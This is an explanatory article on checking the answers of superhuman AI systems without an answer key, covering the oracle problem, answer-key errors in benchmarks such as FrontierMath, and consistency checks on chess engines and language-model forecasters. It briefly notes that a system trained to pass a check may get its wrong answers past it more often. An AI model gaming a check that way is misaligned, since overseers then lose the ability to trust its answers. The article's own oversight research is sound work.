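# How to check the answers of superhuman AI systems when no correct answer is known

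## Checking an answer when the correct one is unknown

Evaluators usually measure an AI system's accuracy by giving it questions with known answers and counting how many it gets right. This answer key stands in for the ground truth, the correct answer to each question. The method only works if someone can write the key, so it fails for questions that nobody has settled and for superhuman systems, which answer a given kind of question better than the best people available to judge them.

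Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that plays better than any human, rates a position with a number between −1 and 1. The number predicts the result under best play by both sides: 1 for a win by the player to move, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Suppose it rates a middlegame position 0.4. A grandmaster who thinks the position is level cannot mark that number wrong, because the program is the better judge. Playing the game out would not settle the question either, since the result depends on every later move by both players. Stockfish, another leading engine, instead ties its evaluations to winning chances. According to its documentation, an advantage of 1.0 means a 50% chance of winning, based on a model fitted to games Stockfish played against itself. Against a weaker opponent, the chance of winning from the same position would be higher.

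Every chess position has a correct value, because perfect play leads to a win, a draw or a loss. But exact solutions exist only for positions with up to seven pieces, as Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) explain in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, and a game starts with 32. People therefore cannot determine whether an engine's individual decisions are correct, though they can easily see whether it wins its games, as Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*.

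### Why a key may be missing

In the chess case, a correct answer exists but the judge cannot determine it. Other questions lack an answer key for different reasons, and the reason affects what anyone can do about it.

Everyone will eventually know whether a forecast was right. To score the predictions of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, Fluri and colleagues would have had to wait to see whether each predicted event happened. Delay is the only obstacle to checking a forecast, but someone who has to act on it this week can't wait for the outcome.

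The obstacle to checking a long mathematical proof is time. Competent people could check it line by line if they had weeks to spare. First Proof, an experiment with wholly or partly AI-written solutions to mathematics problems, began without funding or a formal grading process. Its organisers soon found some of the solutions nearly impossible to vet, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, and for the second round they planned to run the tests themselves and have human referees check every answer. Fluri and colleagues distinguish ground truth that is expensive to obtain from ground truth beyond human knowledge. The line between the two probably shifts with the budget, because a proof that no referee will ever have time to read is one that, in practice, humans can't check.

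For some questions, people disagree about whether a correct answer exists at all. A court that jails a suspect never learns whether the suspect would have reoffended on bail. Even if it did, people would still disagree about the right decision because they weigh fairness differently. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) go further in *Position* and argue that every ground truth is a human construction. One of their examples is a widely used dataset of mushrooms, with labels taken from a field guide. Its makers put mushrooms of unknown edibility into the poisonous class, and nobody recorded which ones they were. A classifier that correctly identified one of these mushrooms as edible could therefore be marked wrong. The thesis seems too broad for a seven-piece chess ending, where the rules fix the answer, but it fits the mushrooms well, along with most questions where somebody has to choose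 the categories before any answer can be right.

### The oracle problem

Software testers faced this difficulty decades earlier. A tester runs a program on some input and has to decide whether the output is right. Testers call whatever makes that decision a test oracle, and they call the problem of finding one the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to work by William Howden in 1978.

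Elaine Weyuker, writing about programs that lack a usable oracle, observed that a tester can often tell that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. DevelopSense, a site on software testing, illustrates this with the cosine function. Its values always lie between −1 and 1, so a program that gives 4.2 as the cosine of 72 has a fault. An answer can pass this check and still be wrong, as 0.8 would be.

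Much of the later work on substitutes for an oracle builds on this kind of partial knowledge. *A Mapping Study on Testing Non-testable Systems*, by Patel and Hierons, lists several techniques, including N-version testing, which compares the outputs of separately written programs for the same task, and metamorphic testing, which checks whether outputs for related inputs are related as they should be. Both have led directly to methods for evaluating AI systems. Much of the other testing literature is harder to apply because it relies on a formal specification of the program's behaviour, and nobody can write one for the correct answers to open questions in medicine or physics. Of the 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 that Barr and colleagues collected, 317 concerned oracles that judge a program against such a specification, and only 56 concerned ways to cope when no automatic oracle exists.

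Barr and colleagues treat ground truth as an imaginary oracle that is always right and that, outside trivial cases, nobody can know. They call a real oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct according to ground truth, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. Fluri and colleagues use the same two words nearly the other way round. They call a test sound if every violation it reports is a real fault. Plainer terms avoid this confusion. A check is any procedure that accepts or rejects an answer without using the correct one. A missed error is a wrong answer that the check accepts, and a false alarm is a correct answer that it rejects. The check's detection rate is the share of wrong answers that it rejects.

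### One answer, a system, a method

People who check an AI system's answers may be asking one of three questions, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. A doctor who gets a diagnosis from the system wants to know whether that diagnosis is right. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system wants to know how often its diagnoses are right. A researcher who has invented a training procedure to make systems truthful wants to know whether it works, including on systems that do not exist yet.

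Fluri and colleagues found, for instance, that Leela, despite its strength over thousands of games, recommended a rook move that allowed checkmate in a position from a master-level game. Averages also hide differences between kinds of question. Sadmine and colleagues scored Leela and Stockfish on endings with three to five pieces, where exact solutions are known for every position. They first tested the engines' neural networks without the usual search through future moves. Stockfish's network made no mistakes in 21,959 winning positions with a rook against a bare king. In drawn positions with a queen against a rook, it chose a losing move 9.6% of the time. A small amount of search removed many of the errors in the endings where they tried it. Still, a good average over easy endings would have been a poor guide to queen against rook, and applying any of these figures to a full board would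 require further argument.

Specialists who cannot give the right answer can often still rule out some wrong ones. A cardiologist, for example, may be sure that a patient's trouble does not come from the heart without knowing where it does come from. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) derives estimates of a model's accuracy from such exclusions alone. The paper tests these estimates on popular benchmarks, where the right answers are available for comparison. Most tests of such methods also use questions that people can already answer, so we can only assume that a method behaves the same on questions that people cannot answer.

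### What a pass is worth

For a single answer, the practical question is how much more confident anyone should be after it has passed a check. That depends on three quantities: the share of answers that are correct before any checking (p), the share of correct answers that pass (a), and the share of wrong answers that pass (b). By Bayes' rule, the probability that an answer is correct given that it passed is

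P(correct | pass) = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

Take a system that gives correct answers 70% of the time, and a check that passes 95% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers:

| | Pass | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 665 | 35 (false alarms) | 700 |
| Wrong | 120 (missed errors) | 180 | 300 |
| Total | 785 | 215 | 1,000 |

Of the 785 answers that pass, 665 are correct, or about 85%. A check that catches 60% of wrong answers therefore raises confidence in an answer that passes from 70% to 85%, though about one in seven accepted answers is still wrong.

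Missed errors reduce confidence in a passed answer much more than false alarms do. If the check raised no false alarms, so that every correct answer passed, confidence after a pass would rise only from 84.7% to 85.4%. If it instead let through only 10% of wrong answers, confidence would rise to almost 96%. The main harm from false alarms is that people throw away correct answers.

The share of answers that are correct before the check matters just as much. On harder questions, where checks are most needed and the same system is right only 30% of the time, an answer that passes the same check has about a 50% chance of being correct.

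When wrong answers pass as often as correct ones, b equals a and the formula returns p, so the check has added nothing, however strict it looks. For example, if a mathematics question asks for a whole number, a check might reject anything else. A capable model will nearly always give a whole number, right or wrong, so a pass should not change our confidence in the answer. If wrong answers pass more often than correct ones, a pass should lower our confidence. This can happen when the check rewards a confident tone and the system is most confident where it is mistaken.

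Both a and b depend on the system that writes the answers as well as on the check. If a developer trains a system to pass the check, its wrong answers may become more likely to pass. Measuring all three quantities also requires an answer key, because it involves counting correct and wrong answers.

### Errors in the answer keys

Answer keys contain errors, and some are easy to see. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports mistakes in fifteen benchmarks, including a school arithmetic problem about balloons whose key lists 9 when the correct answer is 6. Any adult who reads the problem can correct that error, but hardly anyone can correct an error in the key to a question near the limit of expert knowledge.

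FrontierMath is a set of original problems by expert mathematicians, and a typical one takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours to solve. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, announced an AI-assisted review in May 2026. Its notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that about a third of the problems had been flagged for fatal errors, despite expert authorship and vetting. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) gives a higher final figure. The June update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338. Among the 50 hardest problems, Epoch AI corrected 12 and removed 7.

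Even with a correct answer key, a grader can make mistakes. By January 2026, Epoch AI had found a grading fault in one of the hardest problems, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists five models that turned out to have solved it. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example from a physics benchmark. A model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), which equals the key's √6·P/18, but the automatic grader awarded no marks.

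Ansari and colleagues had physicists review six physics benchmarks. On the three that draw on existing exercises and examinations, the reviewers examined 152 cases in which a model had apparently failed, and blamed the question, the answer key or the grader in all but four. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the review. However, the set also shrank from 202 questions to 116, so the two scores do not cover the same questions. For this benchmark and three others, the reviewers looked only at questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. They could not find wrong answers that had been marked correct, so the corrected scores may be somewhat too high.

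Faults in an answer key matter more as systems improve. If a key is right on 90% of questions and a system is right on 95%, and their errors are independent and they never give the same wrong answer, the system will score about 86%. It will be right in roughly two-thirds of the cases where it disagrees with the key. Högberg and colleagues call it a conundrum that people use human-made ground truths to train and evaluate systems meant to surpass human ability. Like any other check, a key for such systems can miss errors and mark correct answers wrong.

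Researchers can check an answer in five ways when they don't know the correct one. They can ask the system related questions and look for contradictions among its answers. They can compare the answers of several models. They can have models question or argue against each other before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. They can break an answer into claims that someone can verify separately. Or they can wait for an outcome that shows whether the answer was right.

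## Testing whether answers contradict each other

A programmer can test a sine routine without knowing any correct values. Because sin(π − x) equals sin x for any angle x in radians, the programmer can run the routine on 1.234 and on π − 1.234 and compare the outputs. If the outputs differ by more than rounding can explain, the routine has a fault. T.Y. Chen and two colleagues proposed this technique, metamorphic testing, in 1998. They called the rule that links the outputs a metamorphic relation.

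*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that one relation can serve for millions of automatically generated tests. Meta, NASA and Google have all used the technique. Relations don't have to be equations. For example, a hotel search for Sydney might return 1,671 results, too many to check by hand. If the user adds a price limit, the new list should contain only hotels from the old one, so any hotel that wasn't in the old list reveals a fault.

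Fluri and colleagues apply the same idea to AI models whose answers people cannot mark. Suppose some questions x₁, …, xₙ stand in a relation P, and P guarantees that their correct answers stand in a relation Q. Then the answers of a model f should satisfy

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

A consistency check pairs a condition P on a set of questions with a condition Q that the correct answers must meet whenever P holds. If P holds and the model's answers don't meet Q, at least one answer is wrong. The tester must be able to verify P and Q but doesn't need any of the correct answers. For example, a model might give Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. No team can win without surviving the group stage, so at least one of the forecasts is wrong.

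If two answers violate a relation that correct answers must satisfy, at least one of them is wrong. The violation doesn't show which one, but counting violations gives a minimum number of errors. If a tester sorts 1,000 questions into 500 separate pairs and 90 pairs violate the relation, at least 90 of the 1,000 answers are wrong. The true number may be much higher, since two wrong answers can still satisfy the relation. With numerical answers, the tester can also calculate a minimum size for the error. If two answers should be equal but differ by d, at least one of them is off by d/2 or more.

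### Relations that correct answers must satisfy

The simplest relation is invariance, where a change to the question should not change the answer. For example, a model should give the same probability that the Cavendish's share of world banana exports will fall below 50% by 2035, however the question is worded. Fluri and colleagues worded each question four ways and measured the gap between the highest and lowest probability.

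The negation test compares a system's answers to a question and its opposite. For example, the probability that women will hold more than half the seats in the US Senate in 2035 and the probability that they will hold half or fewer must add up to 1. The test measures how far the sum is from 1.

Some quantities can move in only one direction. Nobody knows what the men's 100-metre record will be in 2040, but it can't be slower than the record in 2036. Fluri and colleagues asked for the record in five different years and compared the order of the forecasts with the correct order, in which the record never gets slower. They used Spearman's rank correlation ρ, which is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for a complete reversal, and measured the violation as (1 − ρ)/2. This measure is lenient, since a forecaster who swaps two neighbouring forecasts scores only 0.05.

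Bayes' rule connects four probabilities. Let A be a party's victory in a presidential election and B its victory in the popular vote. Then

P(A | B) · P(B) = P(B | A) · P(A)

because both sides equal the probability that A and B both happen. Suppose a model answers 0.75 and 0.6 for the left side and 0.8 and 0.5 for the right. Each number looks reasonable by itself, but the products are 0.45 and 0.40. Fluri and colleagues took the square root of the difference, here about 0.22, as the size of the violation.

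Checking whether answers respect a partial order requires even less knowledge of the right answer. People may disagree about whether a court should release a particular suspect on bail, yet agree that an additional felony should not turn a refusal into a release. Earlier researchers had asked people and models whether a suspect would reoffend. Fluri and colleagues asked instead whether the suspect should get bail, because they thought it conceivable, though unlikely, that beyond some number of crimes a further one lowers the chance of reoffending. In that case, a correct forecaster could break the rule that more crimes never lower the predicted risk.

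### Contradictions in chess engines

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero on four rules:

- If a player has only one legal move, making it should not change the value of the position.
- Playing the engine's own recommended move should hardly change the value.
- If White and Black exchange set-ups and the turn passes with them, the player to move should have the same prospects as before.
- Without pawns or castling, a board has no direction, so turning or reflecting it should change nothing.

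The tests of the first three rules used 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games. Pawnless positions are rare in such games, so the test of the last rule used 200,000 randomly generated ones, in which each side had the same four pieces. It compared Leela's evaluation of each position with its evaluations of seven rotated or reflected versions. Leela ran in a nearly deterministic mode, with 400 steps of search per evaluation. The table shows the share of positions in which evaluations that should match differed by more than a given amount, on Leela's scale from −1 to 1.

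| Rule | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board symmetries | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Exchanged sides | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% |

Leela was consistent most of the time, but it contradicted itself in about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%). In each of these, at least one evaluation was off by more than 0.25, an eighth of the whole scale. In the test of recommended moves, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning before the rook move that allowed checkmate and 0% after it.

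The rows are not directly comparable. For board symmetries, the figure is the largest difference across several versions of a position, so a large gap is more likely than in a single comparison. The rule about recommended moves is also approximate, because the value drifts a little as a game nears its end and uncertainty falls.

More search made Leela more consistent, but slowly. On recommended moves, eight times as much search cut the share of differences above 0.05 from 19.5% to 6.5%, and the share above 0.25 from 0.2% to 0.03%. Across the thresholds, failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6, or roughly 1.4 to 1.9 for each doubling of the search.

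Playing strength is a poor guide to consistency, at least between different designs. Fluri and colleagues also tested two versions of Stockfish, adjusting the search of each until it scored about evenly against Leela. The version with a neural network gave evaluations more than 0.5 apart on 1.1% of recommended moves, compared with 0.2% for the version with hand-written evaluation rules. The hand-written version needed about fifty times as much search to reach the same strength, and it lost most of its advantage in consistency when its search was cut to the other version's level.

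Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, doubt that such tests find real faults. They repeated a study by Méndez and colleagues that had found many violations when Stockfish searched only 10 half-moves ahead, using positions that included random ones, endgames and checkmate problems. Martin and colleagues reproduced those violations, but most disappeared when they used positions from real games and searched 20 half-moves ahead. They traced most of the discrepancies to the order in which Stockfish examines legal moves. Reflecting a position changes that order, which can change the value Stockfish reaches if the search stops early. They consider this a feature of the search rather than a bug.

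That is a good answer for a programmer looking for code to repair, but it is less reassuring for someone who relies on a single evaluation. In one position from a game by Magnus Carlsen, Stockfish at a depth of 20 rated one side's advantage at 0.66 pawns, and at 2.17 pawns after the two sides swapped places. The two numbers should match, so at least one was off by about 0.75 pawns or more, even though the code worked as intended.

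### Searching for contradictions on purpose

Random sampling finds rare failures slowly, so Fluri and colleagues tried an adversarial search, which steers towards inputs on which the model fails. They used a genetic algorithm on Leela, now with 1,600 search steps per evaluation. The algorithm started from 1,000 random pawnless positions and scored each by how much Leela's evaluation changed when the board was rotated by 180°. It kept the positions with the largest changes, swapped pieces between them, made small random changes and repeated the process for up to 20 generations before starting over.

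After 50,000 positions, this search had found differences above 0.75 in 0.09% of them, compared with 0.01% for a random search of the same size. The ninefold gain is a rough figure, because 0.01% of 50,000 is only about five positions, and two more runs of the algorithm gave 0.2% and 0.08%. The algorithm did better only for differences above 0.25, while the random search found more of the smaller ones.

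Access to a model's internals can also guide the search for contradictions. In another experiment, Fluri and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a case before the European Court of Human Rights involved a violation of human rights. When they paraphrased one randomly chosen fact of a case, the classifier's verdict changed only if its original predicted probability of a violation was close to 50%. When they instead paraphrased the fact to which the classifier gave the most weight, the verdict changed in 50% of the cases where it had originally found no violation and in 7% of the cases where it had found one.

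Failure rates from a directed search describe the worst inputs the search could find, so they do not estimate how often a model contradicts itself in ordinary use.

### Forecasts and bail decisions in 2023

Fluri and colleagues ran their forecasting tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. They built 380 sets of related questions and counted a violation as strong if it measured above 0.2.

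| Relation | Sets of questions | GPT-3.5: strong violations | GPT-4: strong violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| One-directional change | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 was far more consistent than GPT-3.5 on every relation except Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues take this as a sign that more complicated relations could keep exposing errors as models improve. But the high violation rates for Bayes' rule may be partly due to how violations are measured. The measure takes the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of only 0.04 counts as a strong violation, whereas the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to a number that is 0.2 away from 1.

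Many of GPT-3.5's worst failures on negation occurred because it overlooked the word "not", or understood the question but reported the probability of the opposite event. The check correctly detected that something was wrong, but it would be a mistake to treat these contradictions as evidence that the model had confused beliefs about the future.

Fluri and colleagues also told the models to write down the opposite question and consider both before answering. GPT-4's strong violations of negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its strong violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on paraphrases and from 58.8% to 68.6% on Bayes' rule. The increases could be chance, since these two tests used only about 100 and 50 sets of questions respectively, but there was no sign that prompting for one kind of consistency improved the others. Training a model to pass a known consistency check may therefore improve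 little else.

For the bail decisions, Fluri and colleagues took the records of 1,560 real suspects and created ten fictional variants of each, five with a worse criminal record and five with a better one. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself in 78 cases (5%). In most of these, the model moved to or from "undecided", and only ten were full reversals between yes and no. Fluri and colleagues attribute the low rate to the small number of facts in each case, which lets a model apply a simple rule. Such a rule can produce consistent answers even if it is a bad way to decide who goes to jail.

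### Language models of late 2025

Language models still contradicted themselves on chess positions at the end of 2025. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to rate positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. They rotated 500 pawnless positions by 180°, which should not change the rating. They counted each original and rotated pair as consistent if the two ratings were within 300 centipawns, roughly the value of a knight or bishop. No model was consistent on more than 10.6% of the pairs.

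The models often failed to read the rotated board. They declined to rate rotated positions 1,367 times, and in 1,324 of these replies they described the position as illegal or impossible. In 818 they wrote that one side had more than one king, although every position had one king of each colour. GPT-5.1 did much better on other changes. It was consistent on 73.2% of pairs when the board was reflected left to right, and on 97.4% when the same position was given once in chess notation and once in words.

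None of these models was a superhuman judge of chess. Their ratings differed from Stockfish's by 330 to 736 centipawns on average, so a comparison with an engine would have shown their weakness even without a consistency test. Five of the six also answered without a reasoning phase, though Gemini 2.5 Flash, which used one, failed on rotation too.

Hu and colleagues also show how an average can hide contradictions. On rotation, GPT-5.1 had the largest average gap between paired ratings, 2,531 centipawns. That doesn't necessarily make it the least stable of the six models, because its average covers 366 of the 500 pairs, while DeepSeek's covers only 32. The rest were left out because the model declined, the request failed or a rating was so extreme that it stood for a forced checkmate. A model that refuses hard questions can look more consistent than one that attempts them, so a fair report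 has to count all the pairs.

### Chance variation between runs

Language models can give different answers to the same question because their output is partly random. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, but some variation can remain even at zero. If a model gives different forecasts for two phrasings of a question, the difference may therefore come from randomness rather than the wording.

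Fluri and colleagues reduced this effect by asking each forecasting question three or six times, depending on the temperature, and taking the median. As a control, they also asked GPT-3.5 the same question four times, word for word. The number of repeats matters because the highest and lowest of four noisy answers are usually further apart than two noisy answers are. At temperature zero, 6% of the control tests showed strong violations, compared with about 30% of the tests that used four paraphrases, so chance could account for about a fifth of the original violations. They reported this control only for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 had strong violations on 12.5% of the paraphrase sets, and if its answers were as noisy as GPT-3.5's, chance would explain nearly half of them.

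Hu and colleagues tested each model on each position only once, so their results cannot separate the effect of a transformation from chance. Chance is unlikely to explain failures on nine out of ten rotated pairs, given how stable some of the same models were when only the format changed, but it could explain much of the smaller differences.

Separating the two causes matters most to someone trying to fix the model. Averaging over many runs can remove random variation, but it won't help if the model reliably gives a different answer when the wording changes. The cause matters less to a user who has only one answer. If a model gives the same event a 30% chance on one run and 60% on the next, at least one forecast is wrong. Fluri and colleagues therefore treat highly random answers as inconsistent when the stakes are high.

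### When both answers are right

A violation proves an error only if the relation holds between the correct answers. Paraphrases are a common weak point. In the forecasting test, three of the four versions of one question were about whether at least 100 people would die in an armed conflict between the United States and China. The fourth was about 100 casualties, a word that usually includes the wounded. A careful forecaster should give the fourth version a higher probability, and the check would count the difference as a contradiction if it exceeded the 0.2 threshold. Fluri and colleagues checked the paraphrases by hand but acknowledge that they may have missed some that describe different events.

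Automated tests for contradictions can produce many false alarms. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 relations from earlier work and used 36 of them to run 561,267 tests on GPT-4 and two other older models. The average violation rate was 18%. They examined 937 violations by hand and reported a "true positive (FP) rate of around 60%". Because "FP" normally means false positive, the share of false alarms could be about 40% or about 60%.

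Several steps in such a test can go wrong. Cho and colleagues used a language model to write the paraphrases and did not formally validate them. To decide whether two free-form answers meant the same thing, they used a similarity score from another model, with a cut-off chosen after looking at examples. Some relations are also doubtful. One in their catalogue shuffles the sentences of a text and expects the same answer, which fails whenever the order of events matters. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) says that a violation may need further analysis before anyone blames the program. With language models, that analysis requires much of the work that automation was meant to save.

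Even a sound relation can lead people to discard correct answers. In one of Cho and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 had to decide whether a description of a man implied that he was performing. It correctly answered that the description left this open, but after a paraphrase it answered that he was performing. Someone who could not tell which answer was right would have had to reject both.

### Why finding no contradiction proves little

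Passing a consistency test doesn't guarantee accuracy, so researchers need to measure whether consistent answers tend to be accurate. A forecaster who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question never violates negation, invariance or Bayes' rule, and a judge who denies bail to everyone never favours the suspect with the worse record. Both pass every test described here for their kind of question without knowing anything about the events or the suspects. A real model's errors can also be consistent in a subtler way, when it applies the same mistaken rule to all the related questions.

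A test that finds no contradictions also covers only the inputs tested. If Leela's evaluations under board symmetries differ by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of positions, a tester who samples 500 positions at random has about a 64% chance of finding no such case. Even 1,000 random tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above roughly 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Most relations apply to too many possible inputs to check them all, so testers cannot prove that a model never violates them. Searching deliberately for violations helps, but a search that finds none may have been too weak.

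A tester can only check relations between answers that someone has thought of. Chess has exact symmetries that an amateur can state in a sentence. For a medical diagnosis or a proposed law of physics, few relations are both certain to hold and hard to satisfy, and paraphrasing the question may be the only test readily available. Cho and colleagues found that, where labels were available, comparing answers with them exposed more faults than checking the relations did.

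## Whether consistent forecasts are accurate forecasts

Researchers can use past events to test whether consistent forecasters also tend to be accurate. They compare the contradictions in each model's forecasts with its Brier score. This score is the mean squared difference between the model's probabilities and the outcomes, which are coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

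### Contradictions as guaranteed profits

Fluri and colleagues used a different formula for each relation, which made it hard to add up the results. Their formula for negation also gave the same score to forecasts of 50% and 60% for an event and its opposite as to forecasts of 89% and 1%, because both pairs add up to 10 percentage points more or less than 100%. The second pair is arguably worse, because the 89% forecast implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen, while the other forecast puts that chance at 1%.

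In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) replaced these formulas with one quantity, the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. The idea goes back to Bruno de Finetti's theorem that probabilities for a finite set of events are consistent if and only if no combination of bets at those odds guarantees a profit. A combination that does guarantee a profit is called a Dutch book.

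At fixed odds, a bettor with a Dutch book could win any amount by raising the stakes. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market whose prices start at the model's forecasts and move as the bettor trades. A bettor who moves the price of an event from p₀ to p receives ln(p/p₀) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) dollars if it doesn't, with negative amounts counting as losses. The arbitrage measure is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee.

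Suppose a model gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election that one of them must win. The bettor moves both prices to 0.5. The bettor loses 0.182 dollars on the winning party, because ln(0.5/0.6) = −0.182, and gains 0.223 dollars on the losing party, because ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223. The profit is about 0.04 dollars whichever party wins.

For forecasts a and b of an event and its negation, the guaranteed profit is

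V(a, b) = −2 ln( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) )

If a and b add up to 1, the expression in brackets equals 1 and the profit is zero. For 0.5 and 0.6, the expression equals √0.20 + √0.30 ≈ 0.995, and the profit is about 0.01. For 0.6 and 0.6, it equals 2√0.24 ≈ 0.980, and the profit is about 0.04, so doubling the excess over 1 roughly quadruples the profit. The forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 give a profit of about 0.057, more than five times the profit from 0.5 and 0.6. Paleka and colleagues count a set of forecasts as a failure if the profit is 0.01 or more.

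They also used a statistical measure that treats each forecast as a frequency estimated from a limited number of simulated futures, and counts how many standard deviations the forecasts are from being consistent.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, keep the odds fixed and cap the total stake at one unit instead. A linear program then finds the combination of bets across all the related events that gives the largest guaranteed profit. Two forecasts of 60% for opposite events give a guaranteed profit of 0.1. To make the forecasts consistent, at least one must change by at least the amount of this profit, and none needs to change by more. Since the correct probabilities are consistent, at least one forecast must be off by that much or more.

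### Ten relations and fourteen forecasters

Paleka and colleagues took 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold, two forecasting platforms, and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. All resolved between May and August 2024, after the tested models' training data ended. GPT-4o combined the questions into sets that should satisfy ten relations, and a language model then checked the sets and rejected those with the wrong structure.

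The forecasters used nine models: two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Llama 3.1. Some models were used in two forecasters, one that answered directly and one that wrote out its reasoning first. Most forecasters answered 5,000 sets of questions, with a separate query for each question.

The table gives the correlation between a forecaster's average violation on the arbitrage measure and its Brier score. A positive number means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

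| Relation | What correct forecasts satisfy | Scraped questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A reworded) | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) when A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
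| And–or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) · P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | P(A) · P(B given A) · P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) · P(B) + P(A given not B) · (1 − P(B)) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

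Consistency on conditional probabilities correlated best with accuracy. Consistency on negation, the simplest relation, correlated moderately with accuracy on the scraped questions, but on the news questions the more consistent forecasters were, if anything, less accurate. With the statistical measure, the correlations for all ten relations together were higher, at 0.85 and 0.66. For some relations, the correlation depended heavily on the measure. For expected evidence on the scraped questions, it was 0.20 with one measure and 0.77 with the other.

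Part of the pattern may arise because some tests are easier to pass by hedging than others. Under the conditions in the table, a forecaster who always says 50% passes seven of the ten relations and fails only "but" and the two conditional ones. Those three have the highest correlations on the news questions. The match is weaker on the scraped questions, where "but" has a correlation of only 0.20.

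### How far to trust the correlations

The plots of these results show 14 forecasters for the scraped questions and 12 for the news questions. If the forecasters were independent, the correlation of 0.49 among 12 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.8, and the aggregate correlation of 0.85 among 14 would have one from about 0.6 to 0.95. The intervals should be wider, because several forecasters are the same model with a different prompt, and all the models come from three companies. The correlation of 0.92 is the highest of 40 for single relations, so luck probably raised it somewhat, but the conditional relation did well on both sets of questions and with both measures.

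Stronger models may simply be better at both tasks. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge this, and for comparison they correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on the college-level part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The correlations were 0.55 for the scraped questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The exam predicted forecasting accuracy almost as well as the arbitrage measure, whose correlations were 0.62 and 0.49. A dozen forecasters are far too few to distinguish such figures. The statistical measure outperformed the exam by a clearer margin.

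Other evidence is mixed. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Raj and others that found little or no correlation between consistency under paraphrasing and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common misconceptions. But Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between consistency and accuracy among 15 models. Each model was given a stock's returns over 60 days and gave probabilities for 14 overlapping events on the next day, such as a fall of more than one standard deviation. The test covered 100 combinations of stock and date.

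The models differed far more in consistency than in accuracy. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Mistral's figure means that at least one of its 14 forecasts for a typical stock was off by about 20 percentage points or more. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. An evaluator could distinguish 101 of the 105 pairs of models with 95% confidence using consistency, but only 32 using the Brier score. Ranking models by consistency would therefore take much less data than ranking them by Brier score, but large differences in consistency on this task went with small differences in accuracy.

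Memorisation may also partly explain the high correlation. Some of the models were trained on data from after the dates they were forecasting. A model that had memorised the outcomes would be accurate and perfectly consistent without any skill at forecasting.

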